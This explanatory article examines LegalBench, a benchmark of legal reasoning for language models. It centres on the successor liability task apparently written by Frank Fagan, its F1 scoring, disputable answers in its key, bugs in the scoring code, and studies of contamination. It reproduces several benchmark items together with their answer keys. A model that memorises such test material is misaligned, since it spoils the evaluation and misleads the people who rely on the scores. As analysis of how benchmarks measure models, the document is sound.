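# Frank Fagan's contribution to LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning in language models

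## Frank Fagan and the making of LegalBench

LegalBench is a public collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A team led from Stanford University released it in August 2023. In *LegalBench*, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the collection and report how 20 models did on it. Frank Fagan, a law professor in Houston, Texas, is one of the paper's 40 authors, most of whom are legal scholars and practitioners. He appears to have contributed a single test on successor liability, the doctrine that sometimes makes the buyer of a company's assets responsible for the seller's debts.

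### Fagan's background

Fagan's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in computers from Grove City College in 1999, followed by jobs at JP Morgan Securities and Commerce Street Capital. He then studied law and economics in Europe on joint programmes of Erasmus University Rotterdam and the University of Bologna, earning master's degrees in 2005 and doctorates in 2011. He received an American law degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 2013. He worked as a lawyer at the US Department of Labor and taught in Australia and France before joining South Texas College of Law Houston as an associate professor in the autumn of 2022. There he taught corporations and corporate finance. The college's staff profile, *Frank Fagan*, now gives his title as Professor of Law and lists AI containment and the governance of training data among his current subjects.

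By 2022, Fagan had been writing about AI and law for several years. His papers included *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion* (2019) and *Competing Algorithms for Law* (2021), both with Saul Levmore, and *Waiving Good Faith* (2020), which used natural language processing, the computer analysis of ordinary text.

### How to test a language model on law

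A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and responds to written instructions. Researchers compare these models using a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. LegalBench has 162 tests, called tasks. Each task has its own instructions and questions, and a model's score depends on how often its output matches the correct answers.

Most tasks use a few-shot prompt, which gives the model instructions and a handful of solved examples. The project's sample prompt for hearsay begins with a one-sentence definition of hearsay as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Five short cases follow, each with its answer. In one, Rebecca told Ronald that she felt unwell, and her statement is hearsay because a party offers it to prove that she was ill. In another, Martin smiled and nodded when an officer asked whether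 he had punched James, which is also hearsay, even though he didn't speak. Alice's answer on the witness stand is not hearsay. The prompt ends with a new case and a blank for the model to fill in with its answer.

This method allowed a single professor with no research budget to contribute. Older legal benchmarks suited models that had to train on many labelled examples before they could do a task. In law, that labelling has to be done by lawyers, who are expensive. Labelling 500 contracts for CUAD, a collection of annotated contracts, cost about $2 million by its makers' estimate. A few-shot test needs only a few solved examples and enough further questions to produce a score. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated that any legal professional could design and build one in a matter of hours.

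### From 44 tasks to 162

That 2022 paper was the prototype. Its four authors, Neel Guha, Daniel Ho, Julian Nyarko and Christopher Ré, all worked at Stanford, and they offered 44 seed tasks in eight families. Of these, 32 were similar: they came from CUAD and involved deciding whether a contract clause was of a particular type. Another six tested one rule of federal procedure at rising levels of difficulty. The remaining six were standalone tasks, including the hearsay task and one on how distinctive a trademark is. The authors tried out five models, but their main purpose was to ask lawyers and computer scientists for more tasks, and they planned to write a larger paper with everyone who contributed.

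The public call for tasks went out in August 2022 according to Guha and Nyarko's 2023 paper, or on 3 September according to LegalBench's news page. The team spread the call through mailing lists and at conferences on computational law. Contributors had to send a table of questions and answers, along with a description of the task, the type of legal reasoning it tested and the origin of the data. They could also include a prompt, and if they didn't, the team wrote one. LegalBench (2023), the project's instructions to contributors, asked for at least 50 samples per task, each under 2,000 words, because most models at the time could take in only a few pages at once. In March 2023 the team stopped accepting tasks through its public code repository and held back most of the questions for fear that future models would train on the answers.

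The organisers checked that each submission was legally correct and worked as a test, and LegalBench promises the same review to later contributors.

The finished collection draws on three kinds of material:

- **Published datasets.** The team often rebuilt these heavily. CUAD, for instance, began as an exercise in finding passages in long contracts, and the team turned it into a series of yes-or-no questions about single clauses.
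- **Unpublished datasets that legal professionals already had.** These were mostly cases or documents that scholars had coded by hand for their own empirical research.
- **New tasks.** Some of the paper's authors wrote these specifically for LegalBench.

By early June 2023 the project had more than 90 tasks. Version 1 came out on 23 August with 162 tasks from 36 data sources. The average task has 563 samples, and the smallest have about 50. In 112 of the tasks, there are two possible answers, usually yes or no. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues later published *LegalBench* in the 2023 datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

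Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 101 rework datasets that other researchers had already published, according to a count from the paper's own lists. Of these, 38 come from CUAD and 34 from a dataset on merger agreements. Individual law professors contributed mostly to the remaining 61 tasks, which are original to the project.

### Who counts as an author

The project invited anyone who submitted a task that met the size rules by 30 April 2023 to become a co-author of the paper. Guha and colleagues describe the task contributors as the paper's authors. Fagan is listed as an author, which is good evidence that he contributed at least one task, but the author list does not show who contributed which task.

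Fagan is fifteenth of the 40 listed authors. His position doesn't reflect how much he did, because the four organisers come first and the other 36 names are in alphabetical order by first name, except that Sharad precedes Shang near the end. He is ninth in an earlier list, from the contributor instructions of June 2023. That list is not alphabetical and its order has no stated basis, so it shows little more than that he had contributed by then.

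Large scientific collaborations often work this way, and the organisers named such projects as their model. Their follow-up project, LegalBench V2, will test whether AI systems can grade legal work. People who supply data for it will again become co-authors, according to LegalBench.

### What the project set out to do

The organisers thought that earlier tests did not suit the new models or the legal profession. Many of those tests measured models that had to be trained for each task, while the excitement about LLMs in law came from their ability to do many tasks from instructions alone. Other researchers had given LLMs professional examinations such as the bar exam, which do not always resemble the work a lawyer would give to a machine. Computer scientists also tended to call any exercise involving legal text "legal reasoning", whereas lawyers use the term for many distinct skills. As a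 result, a lawyer could not easily tell from a high score which of those skills a model had.

Guha and colleagues concluded that lawyers should help design the tests, because they know which skills matter and what a right answer looks like. They also concluded that lawyers and engineers need a shared vocabulary, so that a claim about a model's performance means the same thing to both. Every task in LegalBench comes with documentation that explains its legal significance to AI researchers who have no legal training.

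The brief to contributors was loose. On the project's home page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*, LegalBench's organisers say they gathered tasks that contributors saw as "interesting" or "useful". An interesting task tests a type of reasoning that the contributor thought worth measuring, perhaps one that law students meet in their assessments. A useful task resembles a realistic job for an LLM, such as analysing a contract. The collection therefore reflects what 40 people happened to have or care about, rather than a planned sample of legal work.

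LegalBench does not address whether machines should replace lawyers. The 2022 paper went a little further and said the models could aid attorneys, "not replace them". The 2023 version drops that phrase and leaves the matter to others. Its stated goal is to let the people affected find out empirically what the models can do. It also warns against reading LegalBench as an endorsement of automating legal work, or treating a good score as enough by itself to justify putting a system into use.

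### Six types of legal reasoning

The team took its shared vocabulary from IRAC, a framework that teaches American law students to analyse a case in four steps: Issue, Rule, Application and Conclusion. Guha and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case in which Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in a federal court. The court can hear the case only if the two sides are citizens of different states. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

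The issue is where BusinessMart has its "principal place of business". The rule, from the 2010 Supreme Court case *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, is that a company's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct and control its activities. To apply the rule, a lawyer notes that the chief executive and the board are such officers and work at the headquarters. The lawyer's conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

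LegalBench turns these steps into four types of task:

- **Issue-spotting.** The model decides whether a set of facts raises a particular legal question or area of law. In one task it reads a post from a legal advice forum and says whether the post concerns public benefits.
- **Rule-recall.** The model states the correct rule for a given jurisdiction, or answers a question about what the law there allows. Such tasks are a good way to catch a model that invents law.
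- **Rule-conclusion.** The prompt usually supplies the rule and the facts, and the model gives the legal outcome. Only the outcome counts towards the score.
- **Rule-application.** The model works on the same cases as in rule-conclusion but must also explain how the rule applies to the facts. A person with legal training grades the explanation.

The grader of a rule-application task checks whether the model's explanation is correct and whether it contains analysis. A correct explanation has no errors in the rule, the facts, the outcome, the logic or the arithmetic. Suppose Alice sells Bob her bike, and the model has to decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the body of American law that covers sales of goods, governs the contract. An answer that the UCC applies "because the UCC governs all goods" is correct but contains no analysis, because it doesn't connect the rule to the bike.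 Adding that a bike is a good supplies the analysis. The distinction is sensible because a model can reach the right outcome without being able to justify it. In the 2022 trial, models almost always did markedly worse on explanations than on outcomes.

Much of what lawyers do falls outside IRAC, and two further task types cover some of it. In interpretation tasks, the model extracts or classifies something in a legal text, for example by deciding whether a contract clause gives one party the right to inspect the other's books. In rhetorical-understanding tasks, it identifies the function of a passage of legal argument, for example by deciding whether a sentence in a judge's opinion defines a term. LegalBench's *Task organization* sorts the whole collection under the same six headings.

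The 2022 paper acknowledged that people may disagree about which type a task belongs to, and the team itself reclassified at least one. The task that asks whether a statute lets private individuals sue to enforce their rights was first listed under application and conclusion, but by 2023 it was listed under interpretation.

The paper's own counts also differ slightly. A summary passage gives 16 tasks for issue-spotting, 16 for both rule-application and rule-conclusion, and 119 for interpretation. The itemised description gives 17, 12 and 118. Both give 5 tasks for rule-recall and 10 for rhetorical understanding. The itemised figures are safer to use because only they add up to the total of 162. Interpretation makes up more than 70 per cent of the collection on either count. The successor liability task is one of the 12 for rule-application and rule-conclusion.

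## The successor liability task and the evidence that it is Fagan's

The LegalBench paper does not name the person who wrote its successor liability task. Fagan very likely wrote it, because the paper's description of the task relies on an article he had published about the same doctrine.

### The case for Fagan

The article is "From Policy Confusion to Doctrinal Clarity: Successor Liability from the Perspective of Big Data", a 61-page piece in the *Virginia Law & Business Review*. It is the only scholarship that Guha and colleagues cite in their appendix's description of the task. Their reference list dates it to 2014 and Fagan's curriculum vitae to 2015, but both give the same volume and opening page.

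Guha and colleagues also list the task among those original to LegalBench and not previously online, so its writer was almost certainly one of the 40 co-authors. According to the appendix, law students usually learn the doctrine in a corporate law course and sometimes in corporate finance, the two subjects that Fagan teaches.

At least one other original task draws on the research of a co-author, Gregory Dickinson. A model must identify why a judge asked a lawyer a particular question at a Supreme Court hearing, and the task uses categories that Dickinson had used in an earlier article.

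None of this is conclusive, since any of the co-authors could have cited Fagan's article. Many task descriptions in the appendix explain how the task was built, but the one for successor liability does not. Fagan's curriculum vitae lists the LegalBench paper among his articles but does not mention a task. The project's website could provide better evidence, since a task's page may give a contact. The page for one of the merger agreement tasks, for example, gives the e-mail address of Zehua Li, another co-author. Neither the paper nor the curriculum vitae records any other work by Fagan on the project.

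### The general rule and its four exceptions

Under American law, a company that buys another's assets presumptively takes on none of the seller's liabilities (Matheson, *Successor Liability*, 2011), just as someone who buys a used car does not become responsible for an accident the previous owner caused in it. The Supreme Court was already calling this doctrine familiar more than 120 years before Matheson's paper. The rule is one reason companies buy assets instead of the company that owns them. General Motors and Chrysler both used asset sales in their bankruptcy reorganisations after the financial crisis.

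Successor liability is the exception to this rule. According to Guha and colleagues, a company that buys all or substantially all of a seller's assets is liable for the seller's debts in four situations:

1. Express agreement. The buyer agrees to take on the debts. Ordinary contract law decides whether it did, and a clear clause in the purchase agreement usually prevents a lawsuit. Courts sometimes find an implied agreement where the contract has no such clause.
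2. Fraudulent conveyance. The seller intends to escape a liability by selling, or knows that the sale will have that effect.
3. De facto merger. The deal is a sale on paper but a merger in substance. Courts look at whether the seller's owners become owners of the buyer, whether the seller stops trading and dissolves as soon as possible, whether the buyer takes on the liabilities it needs to keep the business running, and whether the managers, staff, premises, assets and operations stay the same. Some jurisdictions require all four elements and others do not.
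4. Mere continuation. The buyer is the old company under another name. Courts typically require that only one corporation remains after the sale, and that the two corporations have stock, stockholders and directors in common.

Mere continuation has two broader variants. Under "continuity of enterprise", courts weigh a longer list of factors, including whether the buyer kept the same employees, supervisors, factory, product and name, and whether it presents itself as the same business. The list does not include shared ownership. Under the "product line" variant, a buyer that keeps making the seller's products can be liable for harm caused by units the seller made. Courts reason that the buyer can spread the cost of such claims and benefits from the original manufacturer's goodwill.

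### What the exceptions have in common

Guha and colleagues cite Fagan's article for the point that fraudulent conveyance, de facto merger and mere continuation overlap. All three involve inadequate consideration, meaning the buyer paid too little for the assets to cover the liabilities that came with them.

Suppose a company has assets worth $10 million and faces $6 million in claims. If it sells the assets for $10 million in cash, the claimants can still collect in full from the proceeds. If it sells them for $1 million, the claimants can collect at most $1 million, while the buyer holds assets worth $10 million. A seller that wants to avoid paying its creditors may accept such a price. If the seller's owners will also own the buyer, they have little reason to demand a higher price, because they keep the benefit of the assets either way.

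Express agreement is different, because the buyer has chosen to take on the debts and the price does not matter.

According to the appendix, because the exceptions overlap, different courts may apply different exceptions to identical facts and still reach the same policy. The choice of exception then affects a court's reasoning more than it affects who pays.

### What the model has to do

The task has 50 samples, so a single answer can move the score by about two points out of 100. It is tied with one other task as the smallest in LegalBench. The samples average about 72 words. When Guha and colleagues tried the task on language models for their 2023 paper, the prompt included four solved examples.

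For each case, the model has to spot the successor liability issue and name every exception that applies. It does not have to identify the two variants of mere continuation. The appendix prints four cases with their answers. The issue in all four is successor liability, so the answers differ only in the exceptions they name. In none of the four does the buyer owe nothing under the general rule.

In two of the printed cases, a company called Large Incarceration Services buys a substantial amount of the assets of another company, Small Prison. In one, under the contract, the buyer expressly assumes any liability from Small Prison's services, and the correct answer is express agreement. In the other, the contract disclaims liability for a discrimination claim, and Small Prison's owners sell because they fear the claim will bankrupt the company. The correct answer in that case is fraudulent conveyance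 and mere continuation.

The other two cases are a matched pair. Big Pharma buys substantially all of the assets of DW I, the developer of a successful drug that regulates oxygen levels in the blood. Big Pharma takes on only the liabilities necessary to continue DW I's operations. DW I then dissolves. The two management teams overlap somewhat, and Big Pharma keeps 70 per cent of DW I's workforce. Past users of the drug say it harmed them and sue Big Pharma.

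The two cases differ only in who owns Big Pharma after the sale. In one version, DW I's shareholders hold a stake in Big Pharma equivalent to their old stake in DW I. Every element of a de facto merger is present, at least in part: ownership continues, the seller dissolves, the buyer assumes the operating liabilities, and much of the management and staff stays. The answer key gives de facto merger and mere continuation. In the other version, DW I's shareholders own no stock in Big Pharma, so there is no continuity of ownership, and the answer key gives mere continuation alone.

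Changing one fact so that one exception no longer applies is a good way to test legal reasoning. A model that responds to the general features of the story instead of applying the elements will give the same answer to both versions.

### How F1 scores a partly right answer

Most LegalBench tasks have one right answer per question, but a case in this task can have several. Guha and colleagues therefore score it with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall (R) is the share of the correct answers that the model found. The formula is:

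F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In the Big Pharma case with shared owners, two exceptions are correct. A model that names only mere continuation has a precision of 1, because its one answer is right, and a recall of 0.5, because it found one of the two. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. A model that names all four exceptions has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which also gives 0.67. A cautious answer that misses an exception can therefore get the same F1 as one that lists everything.

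The table shows how different answers would score on the two Big Pharma cases.

| Exceptions the model names | Shared owners (two correct) | Separate owners (one correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mere continuation | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| De facto merger | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| De facto merger and mere continuation | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If every case has either one or two correct exceptions, a model that always lists all four will score between 40 and 67 out of 100 without reading the facts. Guha and colleagues report a score of 57.1 on this task for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which is within that range. A score in the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the doctrine.

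The paper's section on evaluation lists F1 as the metric for this task but does not explain how the team combined results from separate cases. Two common methods are to calculate F1 for each case and average the scores, or to add up the right and wrong answers across all cases and calculate F1 once. For a model that names only mere continuation in both Big Pharma cases, the average is 0.83 and the pooled figure is 0.80. This small difference could change the order of two models with similar scores.

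In *fix*, a correction proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub, KensingtonOscupant points out that the project's released scoring script never reaches its F1 function for this task. An earlier line sends the task to a different measure, balanced accuracy with exact matching. Balanced accuracy is accuracy averaged over the possible answers, so a common answer does not count for more than a rare one. Under exact matching, a model that finds one of two correct exceptions gets no credit, whereas F1 would give it 0.67. The proposal does not establish whether the same fault affected the scores in the 2023 paper. Scores produced since then with the uncorrected script may not be comparable with F1 scores.

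### Problems with the answer key

The task scores models on which exception they name. According to the appendix, courts may differ on this even when the facts are identical. Asking whether the buyer is liable would be safer, because courts that choose different exceptions can still agree on liability. It would also be easier, because a model could guess the outcome without knowing the doctrine.

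Some of the printed answers can be challenged even under the appendix's own tests. In the Big Pharma case with separate owners, the printed answer is mere continuation. The usual test requires common stockholders and directors, but this case has no common stockholders. The facts include an overlap in management, which may or may not extend to directors. The case fits the continuity of enterprise variant much better, because Big Pharma kept most of the workforce and some of the managers. The answer is defensible if "mere continuation" includes its variants, as the instruction not to identify them separately suggests.

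That reading creates a second difficulty, because the answer key treats the two exceptions differently once the shared ownership is gone. It omits de facto merger, as in jurisdictions that require all four elements, but keeps mere continuation, as in jurisdictions that accept the broader variant. A model has to apply the first exception strictly and the second leniently to get full marks. A court that looked at the substance of the deal could reasonably find a de facto merger as well.

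The answer to the Small Prison case with the disclaimer is harder to defend. Fraudulent conveyance is clearly right, because the owners sold to avoid the claim. But nothing in the facts supports mere continuation, and there is no mention of common owners, directors or employees. Small Prison apparently still existed when it lost the lawsuit several months after the sale, so two corporations remained. It had also sold only "a substantial amount" of its assets, while according to the appendix the doctrine covers sales of all or substantially all of them. The writer may have been thinking of the argument that the exceptions overlap, but a careful student could leave out mere continuation and lose marks for it.

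The right answer also depends on the state. *Asset Sales Under Texas Law* (Long, 2023) begins by noting that business entities are created under state law. Texas, where Fagan teaches, has rejected both de facto merger and mere continuation. Its Business Organizations Code generally protects an asset buyer from liabilities it did not expressly assume. On the facts given, a Texas lawyer would probably say that no exception applies in either Big Pharma case, and would score zero on both.

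The doctrine can be so unsettled that two courts disagree about whether an exception could apply to the same complaint. In *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, West describes a landlord's lawsuit for unpaid rent against two companies that had bought the assets of Hunter Boot USA but had not taken over its lease. The trial court dismissed the claim. The appellate court reversed and allowed the case to go to trial on a theory of mere continuation, without deciding that the buyers were liable.

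A reasonable reply to these objections is that a successor liability prompt could set out the four exceptions and their tests. The model would then answer under the stated rule, and Texas law would be irrelevant. Guha and colleagues limit LegalBench to questions that they treat as having one correct answer, and the prompt for a rule-conclusion task usually supplies the rule.

How far this reply succeeds depends on the prompt's wording, which is in the project's code repository rather than the paper. Besides listing the four exceptions, the prompt would need to specify that a de facto merger requires continuity of ownership and that mere continuation does not. The solved examples might teach a model that convention without stating it, but the score would then partly measure how well the model had inferred the writer's convention. Even a full statement of the tests would not explain why Small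 Prison's sale counts as a mere continuation.

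## How well LegalBench measures legal ability in AI

LegalBench is now regularly used to rank language models on law. The project's list of users, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, includes HELM Lite, a general set of model tests from Stanford, and Vals AI, a company that compares models on professional work. The list also includes research papers, such as one by Servantez, Barrow, Hammond and Jain (2024) on Chain of Logic, a method for reasoning with rules.

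Vals AI compared 15 models on LegalBench in April 2024, and its leaderboard of 1 October 2026 covers 149. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30.

### What the current scores show

The order of the top three models means very little, because only 0.26 points separate first from third, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a margin of plus or minus 0.33 for that model's score. Of the 149 models, 91 score at least 80 per cent. Vals calls the benchmark "largely saturated" as a single number.

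The leaderboard separates old models from new ones, with GPT 3.5 scoring 64 per cent and GPT 4 Turbo 80 per cent. But some results are hard to believe as measures of legal ability, possibly because some models lose marks for the form of their answers. GPT 5 Nano, from 2025, scores 50 per cent, slightly below the smallest version of Llama 2, from 2023. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scores 67 per cent, while the older DeepSeek V3 scores 81 per cent.

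The results by type of reasoning are more informative. According to Vals, the best models score about 92 per cent on issue-spotting and on legal conclusions, but the top score for rhetorical analysis is 84 per cent. Vals does not list a separate score for successor liability.

These figures cannot be set directly against the scores that Guha and colleagues published in 2023, for two reasons:

- The metrics differ. Guha and colleagues used different metrics for different tasks, including F1 and balanced accuracy, while Vals reports accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 contract clauses have the answer "no". A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 90 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 50.
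- The leaderboard does not list the tasks behind its overall score or explain how Vals averages them. A plain average over all 162 tasks would mostly measure interpretation, which accounts for 118 of them. An average over the six types of reasoning would give the five rule-recall tasks as much weight as those 118.

A score near 88 per cent could mean that the models have mastered most of what LegalBench tests. Faults in the questions and scoring could also be lowering scores, or contamination could be raising them.

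### Faults in the scoring and the questions

In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine public benchmarks in which models must apply written rules, and found faults in all nine. In LegalBench, they focused on two tasks from SARA, a 2020 dataset of questions on American tax law. One of the tasks is to determine how much tax a person owes.

LegalBench's scoring program for that task deletes the decimal point before it reads the answer. If the right answer is $259,487 and a model answers $259,487.13, the program reads $25,948,713 and rejects it. The program would accept $2,594.87, which is a hundred times too small. It also cannot give credit when the right answer is zero, as it is in four of the 96 test cases, so a model that gave every right answer would score only 92 out of 96.

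Xiao and Cai collected answers from three models and scored the same answers twice, first with the original program and then with a corrected one.

| Model | Accepted by the original program (of 96) | Accepted by the corrected program (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 88 |

GPT-6 Luna went from first to last, although no model had changed an answer.

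The fault affects only one task, but it could matter when scores are so close. If a leaderboard used the faulty program and gave all 162 tasks equal weight, a model that wrote its answers in dollars and cents could score about half a point lower than one that used whole dollars. That is twice the gap between first and third place on the Vals leaderboard. Xiao and Cai do not attribute any published score to the fault, and an evaluator that wrote its own scoring program would have avoided it.

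The GitHub user laffycat reported the problem with decimals in September 2026, three years after LegalBench's release. KensingtonOscupant's correction concerns the same released code, which also uses the wrong metric for successor liability. Anyone who relies on that code should check a sample of the marked answers by hand.

The second SARA task asks whether a statement about tax follows from the law and the facts in the prompt. In one case, Alice has a taxable income of $97,407, and the model must decide whether she owes $24,056. According to the answer key, she does. Her tax is $17,544 plus 31 per cent of her income above $76,400, but the prompt leaves out these figures, so a model can get the answer right only by remembering them or by guessing.

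Another doubtful question appears on the Vals leaderboard as a sample. The question is where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe "notice requirements", and the expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notice of a new lawsuit. One model gave Rule 5, on serving pleadings and other papers, as the main source and mentioned Rule 4 as an additional one. Vals marked this answer wrong. Vals AI acknowledges that the question only implies that it is about notice of a suit.

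None of this gives an error rate for LegalBench as a whole. Xiao and Cai screened all 162 tasks but checked only a few in detail, with help from AI models and without legal experts. They found no wrong answers in the tasks on diversity jurisdiction, the rule about when federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but they could not decide whether the answers to some of the hearsay cases were right.

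### Whether the models have seen the questions

LegalBench is at high risk of contamination. Most of its tasks rework datasets that were already public, and the rest have been public since 2023. The successor liability cases were new that year, so the models that Guha and colleagues tried out for their paper had probably not been trained on them, but later models may well have been.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Reasoners or Translators?* how much of SARA various models had memorised. They gave each model a multiple-choice quiz in which it had to pick an original SARA passage over three reworded copies and "none of the above". A model with no memory of the dataset should do no better than chance.

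Models also tend to favour certain positions in a list, whatever the options are. The researchers therefore ran the quiz first with four reworded copies and no original, to find the positions that each model seldom chose. They then put the original in those positions. Their measure of contamination is:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is how often the model picks the original, and pₑ is how often it picks the same position when the original is absent. Suppose a model picks the third option 10 per cent of the time when the original is absent, but 70 per cent of the time when the original is in that position. Then κ is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67 per cent.

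The researchers also altered the numbers in 100 SARA cases that involve arithmetic, changing the facts, the tax rules or both. The table gives their lowest contamination estimate for seven models, followed by each model's accuracy, both as percentages.

| Model | Contamination estimate | Original cases | New facts | New rules | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5 | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
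| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 95 | 86 | 84 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 96 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.2 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 98 | 84 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

On the original cases, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-4o by 19 points. With new facts, the lead fell to 6 points, and with new facts and new rules, GPT-4o was ahead. This pattern would be expected if the newer models' original scores came partly from memory.

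Difficult arithmetic, as well as memory, could explain the lower scores. In the sets with new facts, the false statements were wrong by only 1 to 5 per cent of the correct tax, which is hard to spot without exact calculation. The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-5.1 had a fairly low contamination estimate of 46.9 per cent, yet it fell from 97 to 73 when both facts and rules were new, while Claude Opus 4 fell only to 85. Kordjamshidi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their contamination estimates and the models' scores does not prove causation.

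Two further results help to locate the weakness. When the researchers reworded cases that needed no arithmetic, without changing their meaning, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 92 to 89 per cent, while GPT-5.2's rose from 86 to 92. The researchers also had the models translate the facts into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and had a program apply the rules. Gemini 3 Pro then scored between 96 and 98 per cent on all four versions of the arithmetic cases. It could evidently read the facts, so most of its mistakes probably came from applying the rules or doing the arithmetic.

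The study used the original SARA dataset, not LegalBench's version of it, and tax arithmetic is a small part of LegalBench. But the study's method would suit the successor liability task. A researcher could write new cases that differ from the published ones in one legally important fact, as the two Big Pharma cases differ from each other, and see whether the models' answers change accordingly.

*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) argues that it is unfounded to infer reasoning skills from a language model's good performance on a legal test, because the model might memorise key information or take shortcuts. The paper considers the inference more reasonable for people, though still somewhat doubtful. On this view, a high LegalBench score shows how well a model answers LegalBench's questions, but it counts as evidence of legal reasoning only if the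 model also does well on new questions.

### What the tasks leave out

LegalBench would cover only part of legal work even with perfect scoring and no contamination. Guha and colleagues acknowledged the main gaps in 2023 and hoped later contributions would fill them.

LegalBench has no long documents, all its tasks are in English, and most concern American law. Contracts and corporate law account for 58 tasks each, compared with eight for civil procedure and one for evidence. Only three tasks use the text of statutes. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles, for example, criminal evidence or the law of another country.

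The team also left out questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". This makes scoring simpler, but lawyers spend much of their time on such questions. They are also hard to keep out. For example, Texas rejects two of the successor liability exceptions that the answer key treats as correct.

Some tasks also simplify the law. Hazy Research, the Stanford group whose website hosts LegalBench, explains that the hearsay task ignores the exceptions under which courts admit hearsay. A model could get every case right and still be unable to predict whether a judge would allow the evidence.

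Finally, LegalBench tests each step of legal reasoning separately. In an exam, a law student must apply all four IRAC steps to one set of facts, and an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Guha and colleagues recognised this limitation and planned to add tasks that combine several steps.

### Tests of whole legal assignments

Newer benchmarks give models complete pieces of work. In one example from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the model receives a set of contracts and an internal memo from a corporate acquisition. It has to find the clauses on change of control and assignment, and write a report for the deal team. In LegalBench's closest equivalents, the model receives a single clause and has to decide whether it is of a particular type.

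Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* uses 120 assignments from Harvey, a legal AI company. The model being tested can open, search and edit files, and it produces the kinds of documents a lawyer would. Two other AI models grade the work against a list of criteria. The work passes only if it meets every criterion, and the final score is the average of the two graders' pass rates.

On 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.08 per cent of assignments passed, although it met 96.30 per cent of the criteria. The pass rate is much lower because missing a single criterion fails the whole assignment. If an assignment had 35 criteria and a model had an independent 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 35 only about 27 per cent of the time.

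Artificial Analysis got a similar result when it ran Harvey's benchmark itself. The leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4 per cent of the criteria but passed only 20.8 per cent of the assignments. The two evaluators use different procedures, so their rankings are not comparable.

Ten models appear under the same name on both Vals leaderboards.

| Model | LegalBench score (%) | Assignments passed (%) |
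|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30 | 27.08 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.99 | 12.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.21 | 12.92 |
| GLM 5.3 | 84.84 | 14.58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 84.39 | 18.33 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 83.93 | 10.42 |
| Hy4 Preview | 83.76 | 8.75 |
| Inkling Small | 82.99 | 2.92 |
| Inkling | 82.95 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 82.36 | 10.83 |

The two tests partly agree. Gemini 4 Argon comes first on both, and the Inkling models do poorly on both. But the LegalBench scores span only 6 points, while the pass rates span 24. Inkling Small and DeepSeek V4 Pro are less than a point apart on LegalBench, yet DeepSeek passes nearly four times as many assignments. A law firm choosing between them would learn almost nothing from LegalBench. This mismatch also supports Guha and colleagues' warning that a good LegalBench result does not by itself justify using a system.

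The assignment scores also have weaknesses. A minor omission fails an assignment just as a serious error does, so a pass rate of 27 per cent does not mean that the other 73 per cent of the work is useless. A single mistake by a judge can also fail a good answer. Harvey had to remove 17 criteria that no model could have met and replace a source document that did not match its assignment. Harvey keeps the 120 assignments private, which makes contamination less likely but also prevents outsiders from checking them as Xiao and Cai checked LegalBench.
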